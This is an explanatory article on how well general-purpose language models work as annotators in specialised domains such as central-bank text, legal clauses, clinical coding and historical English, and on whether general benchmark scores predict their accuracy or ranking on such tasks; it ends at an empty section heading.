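# General-purpose AI models as annotators in specialised domains: what general benchmarks do and do not predict

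## What does it mean to use a general-purpose model as an annotator?

Annotation means assigning labels from a fixed scheme to texts or parts of texts. For example, a lawyer might mark the clauses of a contract as "non-compete", "audit rights" or "cap on liability", and a linguist might tag every word of an eighteenth-century letter with its part of speech. People can then count the labels, search them or run a regression on them.

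Until recently people annotated texts by hand, or hand-labelled a few thousand and trained a small model to label the rest. Since about 2023 many have instead used a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which its developer trained on a wide range of text without a particular labelling scheme in mind. The user writes instructions in ordinary language, adds the text, and gets a label back. The labelling is *zero-shot* if the instructions contain no worked examples and nobody has trained the model on the task.

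Anyone who uses a general-purpose model as an annotator must choose one, and the easiest scores to find are those that developers publish with each release. These scores come from *general benchmarks*, which test broad knowledge or reasoning. A *specialist task*, a narrow classification task whose labels follow professional knowledge or a purpose-built set of rules, is a rather different test.

### One sentence from a central bank

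The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States, and investors study its language for signs of tighter policy ("hawkish") or looser policy ("dovish"). In *Trillion Dollar Words*, Shah, Paturi and Chava (2023) made this into a labelling task that researchers still use to test new models. They collected minutes, press-conference transcripts and speeches from 1996 to 2022, kept the sentences that contained words such as "inflation" or "employment", and randomly selected up to five from each document, for a total of 2,379. Ordinary positive-or-negative labels were unsuitable. An increase in employment is good news and an increase in inflation is bad, but the financial sentiment models available at the time rated both as positive.

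For example, in December 2017 many participants expected that "cyclical pressures associated with a tightening labor market" would "show through to higher inflation". An annotator has to decide whether the sentence signals tighter policy, looser policy or neither.

The label depends on the *codebook*, the written definitions and rules for when each label applies. A sentence is hawkish if it indicates future tightening, dovish if it indicates future easing, and neutral if it is mixed, indicates no change or has no direct bearing on the policy stance. The codebook also has specific rules for eight topics. Rising inflation and falling unemployment are hawkish, while a stronger dollar, a shrinking trade deficit and rising labour productivity are dovish. Some rules depend on stock phrases. For example, "price stability" indicates dovish when it appears next to "maximum employment" and hawkish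 when it appears next to "sustained growth". The 2017 sentence is about rising inflation, so its label is hawkish.

The user puts the question to a model in a prompt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that addressed the model as an expert in the field, gave it the whole codebook and the sentence, and asked for only the label, in a fixed form of words. Two years earlier, Shah and colleagues had given ChatGPT a much less detailed prompt, with one line per label and none of the eight topics. A model given that prompt has to infer that a shrinking trade deficit counts as dovish, whereas the full codebook states the rule. A score therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, as Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) stress in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*.

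The model replies in text, and a few lines of software extract the label. Some newer services, called "decision models", instead return a probability for each permitted label. *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) tested two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

The last step is to compare the model's label with the *gold label*, the human reference. In this dataset, two annotators labelled the sentences independently and then checked their labels against each other. They labelled the 2017 sentence hawkish, so a model gets a point only if it returns "hawkish". On 1,000 sentences from this task, Jev matched the gold label 73% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 66%. For comparison, *LabelFusion-TS* (Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser, 2026) reports that 48% of the sentences in the dataset are neutral, so a program that labelled every sentence "neutral" would be right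 about half the time.

### Exam answers and project conventions

General benchmarks look like exams. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, physics and health. For Humanity's Last Exam, specialists wrote very hard questions, each with one checkable answer. The correct answers rest on public knowledge, so they don't depend on which team wrote the questions.

The correct label for a text depends on the operational definition in use, so it can change when the definition changes, even if the text stays the same. Agreement with gold labels measures conformity to that definition, as Tichý and colleagues put it, and does not show that the underlying analysis is valid.

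Annotation projects on central bank text have defined "dovish" differently. Kanganis and Keith (2025), in *Op-Fed*, object that under the 2023 definitions the remark "U.S. inflation remains muted" counts as dovish, although it proposes no action. Their own codebook, written for verbatim transcripts of FOMC meetings, has the annotator decide first whether the speaker expresses an opinion, then whether that opinion concerns the tools or actions of monetary policy, and only then whether the sentence entails or contradicts "We should tighten monetary policy". A bare remark about muted inflation would be excluded before the last step, so the same sentence is dovish in one project and has no stance in the other, though neither team has made an error. Shah, Sukhani and colleagues (2025), in *Words That Unite The World*, extended the task to other countries, with a separate annotation guide for each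 of 26 central banks and a fourth label, "irrelevant", for salutations and logistics.

The choice of what to show the annotator is also a convention. Unlike an exam question, a sentence taken from a meeting often can't be understood on its own. "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal" is unclear without the proposal, which in that case came 19 sentences earlier. Kanganis and Keith estimated that 65% of transcript sentences need surrounding context before anyone can judge their stance, but the 2023 task shows one sentence at a time. Schlee and colleagues argue that hedged phrases lose part of their meaning this way. When the Committee promised in June 2019 to "act as appropriate to sustain the expansion", the annotators chose dovish, but the same promise in the middle of a run of rate rises would have read quite differently.

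Annotation also differs from an exam in that the model answers the same question about thousands of items, rather than many different questions once each. The hard cases cluster near the boundary between two similar labels.

It is still reasonable to expect some connection between exam scores and labelling performance, because broad knowledge and skill in following instructions help with both. For example, the FOMC codebook has a rule about narrowing spreads on Treasury bonds, which a reader cannot apply without knowing what a spread is. But it is unclear how strong the connection is.

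### How annotators and models get their scores

*Accuracy* is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the gold label. It is the natural first measure, but it is very misleading when one label is rare.

Two further measures look at one label at a time. Take the label "hawkish". *Precision* is the share of the texts the model called hawkish that really are hawkish according to the gold labels. *Recall* is the share of the truly hawkish texts that the model found. F1 combines them:

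F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label's F1 score is high only when its precision and recall are both high. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a label with ten examples counts as much as one with ten thousand.

Now suppose that 10 out of 100 texts are positive, and a model answers "negative" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, which is misleading because the model doesn't distinguish between the texts at all. For the negative label, precision is 90/100 = 0.90 and recall is 90/90 = 1, which gives an F1 of 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. For the positive label, the model finds none of the ten texts, so recall and F1 are both 0. Macro-F1 is the average of 0.95 and 0, or about 0.47.

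Many papers instead report *weighted F1*, which averages the same scores in proportion to how common each label is. The do-nothing model then scores high again, at 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Readers who see "F1" in a table should check which version it is.

This happens in one task from the study by Liu and colleagues, which is to predict from the transcript of an earnings call whether a company's next-quarter earnings will beat or miss analysts' forecasts. Companies usually beat them, so always answering "beat" gives an accuracy of 0.85 and a macro-F1 of 0.46. Jev had a lower accuracy, 0.67, but a higher macro-F1, 0.52.

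In FOMC text, the mix of labels depends heavily on how the sentences are sampled. Roughly half of the keyword-filtered sentences in the 2023 dataset carry a stance. In *Op-Fed*, one of the two authors labelled 200 randomly drawn transcript sentences and found a stance in only 15, though the documents and codebook also differ. A model that always answered "no stance" would be right on 92.5% of those 200 sentences, with a macro-F1 of about 0.32 over three labels.

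Rare labels also lower the macro-F1 of models with high accuracy. Tichý and colleagues recorded a best accuracy of around 97% on part-of-speech tags in eighteenth-century letters, where 139 tags were in use, but macro-F1 was around 87%. The gap matters only if the user cares about the rare tags. In law or medicine, the rare label is often the reason for annotating.

*Krippendorff's alpha* answers a different need. It measures agreement among annotators without treating any of them as the reference, and it corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

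α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the earlier example of 100 texts, the human and the do-nothing model can be treated as two annotators. They disagree on 10 texts, so observed disagreement is 0.10. Together they produced 200 labels, 190 negative and 10 positive, and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × (10/200) × (190/199), or about 0.095. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.095, or roughly −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance even though the two annotators agree on 90 per cent of the texts.

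Researchers mostly use alpha to check how consistently people can apply a codebook, before any model is involved. The three economics students who labelled the *Op-Fed* sentences reached an alpha of 0.55 on stance, which means they disagreed 45% as often as would be expected by chance. Kanganis and Keith call this moderate and point out that other difficult labelling tasks in social science have similar values. Gold labels made with this much disagreement contain noise.

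### From crowd workers to experts

The practice took off after *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Trained political science students supplied gold labels for the relevance, topic, stance and framing of 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation on social media. ChatGPT and the crowd-workers then did the same job from the same codebook. ChatGPT's zero-shot accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what a crowd-worker's cost.

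ChatGPT did beat the crowd workers, but the study could not show whether it was more accurate than the trained students, because their labels were the answer key and only the texts on which they agreed counted. Its accuracy on the relevance tasks ran from 59% to 83%. ChatGPT was also more consistent with itself (91% to 97% across repeated runs) than the students were with each other (79%), but these are raw percentages, and a model could reach 100% by giving every text the same label.

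Tseng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 as annotators in finance, law and biomedicine, and concluded that strong models could not yet directly replace expert annotators. Language models had passed law-school tests and the bar exam, which raised the hope that they could also do a lawyer's labelling.

### Level, ranking and progress

People who choose an annotator by its benchmark score could be making any of three predictions, and they usually don't say which.

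The *level* prediction is that a high benchmark score means high accuracy on the user's own task. Few people would expect a model that scores 90% on an exam to label 90% of contract clauses correctly, but it is common to assume that an expert-level model's labels need no checking. Someone who assumes this will skip the gold labels altogether.

The *ranking* prediction is that the model at the top of the general benchmark table is also the best one for the task. It can hold or fail at any level of performance. Whether it holds can also depend on the measure, because accuracy and macro-F1 can rank the same models in opposite orders, as they did on the earnings calls.

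The *progress* prediction is that the next model will score higher on the benchmark and therefore label better. People who rely on this prediction postpone projects until the next release, or pay to relabel old datasets whenever a new model comes out.

Exam scores can predict how models rank on a labelling task without predicting their scores on it, and vice versa. Suppose three successive models score 60, 75 and 90 on an exam and 62, 64 and 66 on the task. The exam ranks the models correctly but overestimates the newest one's task score by 24 points, and a 30-point gain on the exam corresponds to a gain of only 4 points on the task. Now suppose three rival models score 88, 89 and 90 on the exam and 92, 95 and 91 on the task. The exam scores are close to the task scores, but the model ranked first on the exam is the worst annotator of the three.

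Evidence for one of these predictions is therefore weak evidence for the others. Comparing a weak model with a strong one can support broad rankings without helping someone choose between two strong models. If some gold labels are wrong, they also limit measured progress in a way that exam scores don't reveal, because a model loses marks for labelling those texts correctly.

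## How accurate are current models on specialist labelling tasks?

In August 2025 Tseng and colleagues tested the level prediction directly. They drew 200 items from each of five existing datasets (two from finance, two from law and one from biomedicine), all of which had a full codebook and labels on which human experts had reached consensus. Four ordinary chat models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) used the codebooks to label the items. So did two *reasoning models*, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which work through a problem at length before answering.

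| Dataset | What the annotator decides | Labels | Four chat models | Better reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | Type of a contract clause | 32 | 83.5–86.5% | 87.0% |
| CODA-19 | Role of a passage in a research abstract | 5 | 63.5–79.5% | 84.5% |
| FOMC | Hawkish, dovish or neutral | 3 | 63.0–71.5% | 74.0% |
| REFinD | Relation between two names or figures in a company filing | 22 | 59.0–67.5% | 73.0% |
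| FoDS | Function of a paragraph in a court decision | 7 | 43.0–47.0% | 46.5% |

The chat models averaged between 64% and 69% over the five datasets, so they mislabelled about one item in three. The variation between datasets matters more than these averages. Contract clauses and court decisions are both legal material, yet the same models' accuracy differed by about 40 points between the two tasks. The number of labels doesn't explain the gap, since the contract task had 32 and the court task only seven. Knowing that a model had passed a bar exam would not have helped anyone predict its accuracy on either task.

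Tseng and colleagues then tried several ways of spending more computation on each item:

- *Chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks the model to think step by step before it answers, lowered the average accuracy of all four chat models, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.
- *Self-refinement*, in which a model drafts a label, reviews it and revises it, lowered the average of the two models they tried it on, by 0.3 and 1.4 points.
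- *Self-consistency* takes the most common of five separately reasoned answers. It raised the same two averages by 0.2 and 0.7 points, which is very little for five answers per item.

These techniques had greatly improved results on other kinds of problem. Tseng and colleagues speculate that the models misread the specialised guidelines, in which case longer reasoning would only build on the misreading.

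The reasoning models did somewhat better, averaging about 72% and 73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet significantly beat the best chain-of-thought result on two of the five datasets, but neither reasoning model significantly beat the best plain prompt on any. I would not read that as proof of no gain, because 200 items is a small sample. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five-point lead over the best plain prompt on the research abstracts was not statistically significant.

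In the last experiment, three models each labelled an item and gave their reasons. If the labels differed, they saw one another's answers and labelled the item again, for at most two rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Accuracy rose on all five datasets after discussion, but stayed below the maximum Tseng and colleagues considered possible, which assumes that discussion can only recover a correct label if at least one model proposed it at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when the others had the right one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but often in the wrong direction. By the end the models agreed almost perfectly on every dataset, including the court decisions, where none of them had reached 50% accuracy alone. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

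Newer models have superseded all six, so these figures are a baseline for measuring progress and not an estimate of what current models can do. The prompts were also deliberately plain, and Tseng and colleagues expect careful tuning would raise the scores.

### Better than crowd workers, worse than experts

Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues (2024) had already reported a much more favourable result on one of the five datasets, REFinD. In *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, they ran GPT-4 and two other models on 3,598 REFinD items that individual crowd workers had also labelled. Given the same instructions as the workers, GPT-4 matched the experts' label on about 65% of items, compared with 41% for the crowd workers.

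One item shows why the crowd did badly. According to a filing, Mississippi Power Company was incorporated in Maine on November 24, 1924 and admitted to do business in Mississippi on December 23. The crowd workers labelled the relation between the company and the December date "formed on". The experts chose "no/other relation" because the company already existed.

Aguda and colleagues concluded that strong models could replace non-expert crowd workers, though none matched the experts. GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy on that dataset in the 2025 study, 67.5%, but there it counted against the models because the standard was expert consensus. A firm would gain 24 points in accuracy by switching from crowd workers to GPT-4, but would have to accept errors on about a third of its data if it used the model in place of financial analysts.

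Neither study measured how often an expert working alone would match the consensus. That rate is surely below 100%, so both studies probably overstate the gap between a model and a single expert.

### Progress since 2023 on social-science tasks

Measuring progress fairly requires comparing old and new models on the same items, with the same instructions and scoring. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) provides such a comparison. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated a 2023 evaluation by Ziems and colleagues, using 18 of its classification tasks and 7,977 of its items. The tasks include spotting misinformation, identifying features of Indian English and judging whether a word has changed its meaning. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 19 language models zero-shot, with the original prompts plus one line asking for a confidence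 score.

They could compare the results with 2023 scores from GPT-4, also zero-shot, and from RoBERTa, a small 2019 language model that Ziems and colleagues had *fine-tuned* (trained further on labelled examples) for each task. The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for 11 of the tasks. "Match" means that the best 2026 model scored within three points of RoBERTa.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4 (2023) | Best language model (2026) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa (2023) | 2026 model against RoBERTa |
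|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in conversations | 50.0 | 28.6 | 75.0 | 33.3 | Lead |
| Stance | 33.3 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.1 | Lead |
| Change in word meaning | 50.0 | 21.2 | 84.9 | 62.3 | Lead |
| Discourse acts | 14.3 | 16.7 | 71.1 | 49.6 | Lead |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 26.9 | 83.9 | 81.6 | Match |
| Power relations | 49.5 | 42.0 | 71.1 | 72.7 | Match |
| Ideology of documents | 33.3 | 51.5 | 82.6 | 85.1 | Match |
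| Figurative language | 25.0 | 17.5 | 92.5 | 99.2 | Lag |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 75.8 | Lag |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 71.6 | Lag |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 6.4 | 31.4 | 71.6 | Lag |

The best 2026 model beat GPT-4 on every task except stance, where they were nearly level, and character tropes, where GPT-4 was well ahead. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, which weakens the apparent support for the progress prediction. On seven of the 18 tasks, GPT-4 had scored below random guessing. Difficulty with a task would produce scores close to chance, so scores far below it suggest refusals or answers that the scoring software could not read. A newer model can fix those problems without understanding the texts any better. On the other 11 tasks, the median gain was about 8 points in three years. That figure still favours the newer models, because it compares the best of 19 with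 a single older one.

RoBERTa still beat the best 2026 model on 9 of the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues released a fine-tuned score. Its margin was less than three points on four of the nine, and 40 points on empathy. Three of the language models' eight wins also need careful interpretation, because RoBERTa had scored at or near chance on those tasks and so had learned almost nothing from its training examples.

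Across the 18 tasks, the median macro-F1 of the best language model on each task was about 70, and only one score passed 90. The best model was chosen after the results were known, and it differed from task to task. The strongest single model had a median of 67 on the 15 tasks that Ibrahim and Zaki used for their main comparisons. However, the prompts dated from 2023 and the OpenAI and Google models ran at a low reasoning setting, so a determined user could probably do better.

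The decision model Jev, Ibrahim and Zaki's main interest, trailed the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points. But it labelled all 7,977 items for 21 cents, while the language models cost between 34 cents and $63.

### Historical English is nearly solved

Tichý and colleagues obtained far higher scores, although the two studies had several models in common, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. They made 293 runs with 48 models on nine tasks in English linguistics. Each request contained one marked word or phrase, its context and sometimes further information, such as the grammatical case of a noun.

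In Middle English the spelling *loues* can stand for "loaves" or "love", and the model has to decide which is meant. The best runs got more than 99% of such cases right. On the same task, an experienced postgraduate scored 93% and a professor of Middle English 99%. On Old English, the best models found the right dictionary headword for 98.7% of 2,846 words, with the help of software that checked each answer against a dictionary. They were also about 98% accurate at deciding whether an ambiguous noun was singular or plural. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller open-weight model, got only 61% on that task, so high accuracy there depends on using a strong model.

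High accuracy can also reflect easy items. The best run at modernising sixteenth- and seventeenth-century spelling scored 98.0%, but a program that copied the text unchanged would have scored 74%.

The lowest of the nine top scores was 93.6%, for correcting the prepositions of Spanish learners of English. Models scored about 95% on classifying the uses of *like* in conversation ("my friends have got like nose rings"), compared with 98% for expert annotators. Film reviews were also among the harder tasks, at 95.3%, although people need no training to tell whether a critic liked a film. Models had more trouble with film reviews than with Old English, so a specialist subject does not by itself make a labelling task hard.

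Some features of the design favour high scores. Tichý and colleagues knew the annotation procedures well and wrote the prompts accordingly, and the top score for each task is the best of many runs on the same items. Coverage was also uneven, as they tested fewer than half of the possible pairs of model and task. Still, picking the best run could not raise a score from 70% to 98%. It would have been right to expect near-expert labels on tasks like these.

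### Finding the passage as well as labelling it

In the linguistic tasks, someone had already marked the word to be labelled. In many real projects, the annotator must find each relevant passage, or *span*, before choosing its label. Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this task in *Semantic Span Annotation*, using 100 documents from each of five datasets. Each model had to copy out the document with tags around the relevant spans. A span counted as correct only if its beginning, end and label all matched the gold annotation.

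Even with label definitions and three worked examples, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged an F1 of only 37.6% over the five datasets. The models mostly failed by leaving spans out. In the phrase "intensive early intervention for children with pervasive developmental disorder", for instance, one model tagged the disorder but missed the treatment and the age group. When a model found a span, it usually got the boundaries right, and a more lenient scoring rule raised the average by less than three points.

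Definitions raised scores substantially where the labels were unfamiliar. One dataset uses 139 tags from XBRL, the system American companies use to mark figures in their financial filings. Opus 4.6 scored 8.8% when given only the tag names and 57.5% when given a definition of each tag. That jump probably rests on few cases, because the dataset averages only 0.3 tagged figures per text, or about 30 in a sample of 100 texts. But all eight models improved by at least 24 points, so the definitions clearly helped.

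On personal data such as names and account numbers, definitions lowered the scores of all eight models on synthetic financial documents and changed little on a second dataset. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned these categories in training and that the definitions interfered with what they had learned.

### Clinical codes

Hospitals and doctors turn their notes into standard codes for billing and statistics. The American version of the International Classification of Diseases, ICD-10-CM, has about 72,000 billable codes, and the annotator must pick every one that applies.

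Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 notes from five sources. With a simple instruction to code them, it scored an F1 between 29% and 49%. They then told the model how each dataset's coders worked, for example whether they coded only the main complaint or every problem in the record. On the four sets of outpatient notes, the scores rose to between 55% and 70%. The model's medical knowledge had not changed, so a good part of the apparent error came from its not knowing local practice.

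The description did not help with the fifth source, discharge summaries from a hospital in Boston, where F1 fell from 48.8% to 46.1%. These patients had 14.5 codes on average, compared with 2.3 for the outpatients. The hospital's coders had also worked from the full patient record, whereas the model saw only the summary, so some codes may have been impossible to infer.

Agreement between human coders is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. Two teams coded the same 110 outpatient notes, and their codes overlapped by 73%. This overlap is the number of shared codes divided by all the codes either team used, which is a stricter measure than the F1 used to score the model. Converted to F1, the teams' agreement is between 73% and 84%. Opus 4.8, given a description of the coders' habits, scored 66% against one team and 70% against the other, so it was closer to the human level than the raw scores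 suggest, though still below it. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* cites agreement between coders as low as 60–80% on complex cases.

Purpose-built systems struggle as well. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes a clinical coding model trained on 500,000 hospital episodes. Its F1 was 71% over all admissions and about 58% on complex acute cases once routine dialysis visits were excluded.

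Weaker general-purpose models perform very poorly on this task without further training. Wang, Li and colleagues prompted two small open-weight models to code discharge summaries from the full list of codes (*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, 2026). Neither model scored above 6% F1, while a classifier trained on the same hospital's records reached 59.7%. These scores were calculated by pooling all the codes before computing F1, so they are not comparable with those of Shing and colleagues.

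The task becomes much easier when software first narrows the choice. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, a search engine retrieved likely codes for 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, and 33 models only had to choose among them. The codes came from a simpler classification for primary care, and 28 of the models scored above 80%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the difference comes more from the form of the task than from newer models.

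### Legal classification

There is little evidence on how well the strongest 2026 models perform legal tasks. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, on 350 clauses from online terms of service. The prompt contained the European Union's rules on unfair contract terms, and the model had to label whether each clause broke them and how. Its macro-F1 was 74.9%. It caught 95% of the unfair clauses, but almost a third of the clauses it flagged were lawful. It wrongly flagged half of the lawful clauses on liability and the scope of the service. Adding eleven rules learned from the task raised macro-F1 to 86.0%, which again suggests that the model lacked the conventions of the task more than general legal knowledge.

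*LegalBench-BR* (2026) reports a wider gap on decisions from a Brazilian state court. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 65.7% of them correctly and GPT-4o mini 60.0%, while a small fine-tuned model reached 87.6%. The two general-purpose models were small and date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. Another Claude Haiku model also helped produce the gold labels.

The most demanding test is labelling how a later court treated an earlier case. Lawyers have to check this before relying on an old case, because a later court may have overruled it, criticised it or merely *distinguished* it, meaning the court found that it did not apply to different facts. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 239 citations that a legal expert had reviewed, giving each model the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. Where the expert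 had accepted more than one label, any of them counted as correct. The best accuracy was 79.1% with five broad categories and 67.7% with the detailed scheme that commercial citation services use.

Both figures look less impressive next to the score from always choosing the most common label. "Limited or distinguished" fits 156 of the 239 citations, so always choosing it would score 65%. On the detailed scheme, always choosing "distinguished" would score 55%. The best model on that scheme never correctly predicted seven of the fifteen labels, including "reversed by", although several of the seven had only one or two examples.

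For a lawyer, the most serious mistake is to cite a case that is no longer good law. In the broad labelling scheme, 30 of the citations belonged to the "invalidated" category, and the most accurate model found 21 of them. Nobody could have told from its overall accuracy of 79% that it missed nearly a third of the invalidated cases. The models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

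## Does a model's general ranking predict its ranking on a specialist task?

A model's general ranking predicts its ranking on a specialist task if the candidates range from weak to strong, but hardly at all if they are all strong. People choosing an annotator have usually ruled out the weak models already and want to know which of five or six good ones to use.

Some evidence seems to show that a model's general ranking predicts its ranking on a specialist task, and some seems to show that it doesn't. A formula from psychometrics shows how both findings can be correct.

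### Strong models label better than weak ones

The most direct evidence that a model's general ranking predicts its specialist ranking comes from *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' exam scores with their labelling results. Eighteen models, from very small open-weight ones to GPT-4o, labelled texts for 37 social-science tasks. The researchers then used the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and counted a conclusion as wrong if the human labels led to a different one. Models that scored above 50% on MMLU-Pro led to wrong conclusions about 30% of the time, compared with nearly 50% for models that scored below 20%.

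Random labels were wrong 53% of the time, so the weakest models were barely better than chance at annotation. They were also not far above chance on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten possible answers. Their low benchmark scores correctly indicated that they were unsuitable as annotators.

Higher up the scale it was much less informative. Going from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion one cut the rate of wrong conclusions from 50% to 37%, but going to 70 billion cut it only to 32%. The seven best models all fell between 31.2% and 34.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did very slightly better than the 72-billion one. Current frontier models all score far above 50% on MMLU-Pro, so that threshold no longer rules out any serious candidate.

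A more general reason to expect rankings to carry over is that benchmarks mostly agree with one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding, agreed nearly as well as benchmarks of the same kind.

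Statisticians often summarise this sort of agreement as a *general factor*, a single hidden quantity that accounts for as much as possible of what the scores have in common. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for one in 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard, using the 96 entries with scores on all of them. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75% of the total variation, for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

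Zhu also ran a test closer to the situation of someone choosing an annotator. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Zhu removed each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other 11. The average explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, a correlation of about 0.88. This is the best case for the ranking prediction, but the test was favourable because the 11 predictors included the other three work benchmarks. None of the 12 is an annotation task with a codebook.

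Models' scores on exams in different subjects agree even more closely. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models in 56 subjects of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.916, although the least related pair reached only 0.489. But about 98% of the models were community modifications of a fairly small set of open-weight models. The models ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, a spread that by itself produces high correlations. All the subjects also use four-option questions, so a model that handles that format badly does badly on all of them. A correlation between exam scores in law and marketing is therefore only weak evidence about how well models label court decisions.

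### Why benchmarks agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations of the general factor, which have very different implications for specialist tasks. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

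Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but results on an unusual labelling task would differ. In the deep world, a better model labels paragraphs of court decisions better even if its developer has never thought about them, whereas in the contingent world it does so only if the developer has worked on something similar.

There is a little evidence that a model's relative strengths depend on what its developer chose to focus on. Epoch AI analysed its benchmark data statistically and found that the largest component, a general one, captured about half the variation. A second, much weaker component separated models that are good at operating software from models that are good at vision and advanced maths. The five models at the software end were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models were not exceptional at maths. The second component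 was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

Epoch AI suggests that a better test is to check whether general capability correlates with scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that the models cannot have seen in training. A specialist task with a private codebook comes close to being such a benchmark.

Release date is another part of the explanation. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks that cover several years of models will agree. Removing the effect of release date lowered the general factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero. Whatever the exact figure, Zhu concludes that a leaderboard mixing models released many months apart ranks them largely by date,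 whereas a buyer normally has to choose among models available at the same time.

### The winner changes from task to task

In Ibrahim and Zaki's 2026 results, six language models each came first on at least one of the 15 main tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive model in the study, came first on none. The table shows the eight models with the highest median macro-F1 (multiplied by 100).

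| Model | Median macro-F1 over 15 tasks | Tasks won | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.9 | 5 | $0.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.3 | 0 | $7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.2 | 1 | $1.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 1 | $1.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.3 | 3 | $3.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9 | 3 | $6.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4 | 0 | $1.42 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 63.2 | 2 | $0.60 |

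The decision model Jev would be a seventh winner, since it beat all 19 language models at identifying features of Indian English.

The number of winners doesn't show that each model has its own specialities. If eight equally good models competed on 15 tasks and luck decided each winner, about seven would win at least once on average (8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁵) ≈ 6.9). Luck certainly played a part here. On nine of the 15 tasks, the winner led the runner-up by less than one point, but the margin of error on a typical score was about four points because the tasks had at most 500 items each.

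Fable 5.1 had the second-highest median and was within three points of the best model on seven tasks, but it was no better than models that cost a fraction as much. A researcher who used Gemini 3.8 Flash for every task would have been a median of 1.6 points behind the best model for each task, and 5.4 points behind at worst, for about a ninth of the price of Fable 5.1. However, nobody could have known before the study that Gemini 3.8 Flash was the one to pick.

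Tichý and colleagues found the same pattern in linguistics. They considered GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the largest models in their families, too expensive to run on all nine of their tasks, so they tested them only on classifying *like* in conversation. Fable 5.1 narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra, but the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both. The task had only 115 items, so one changed label moves a score by almost a point. This makes the result weak evidence about which of the three is best, but better evidence that expensive models with a high general standing had no clear advantage on this task.

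On some tasks, the models' scores are too close for a ranking to mean much. Tichý and colleagues tested models on ambiguous Middle English spellings, and all but one were more than 95% accurate, with most above 99%. For a task like that, the sensible choice is the cheapest model that is accurate enough.

### A benchmark in the wrong language

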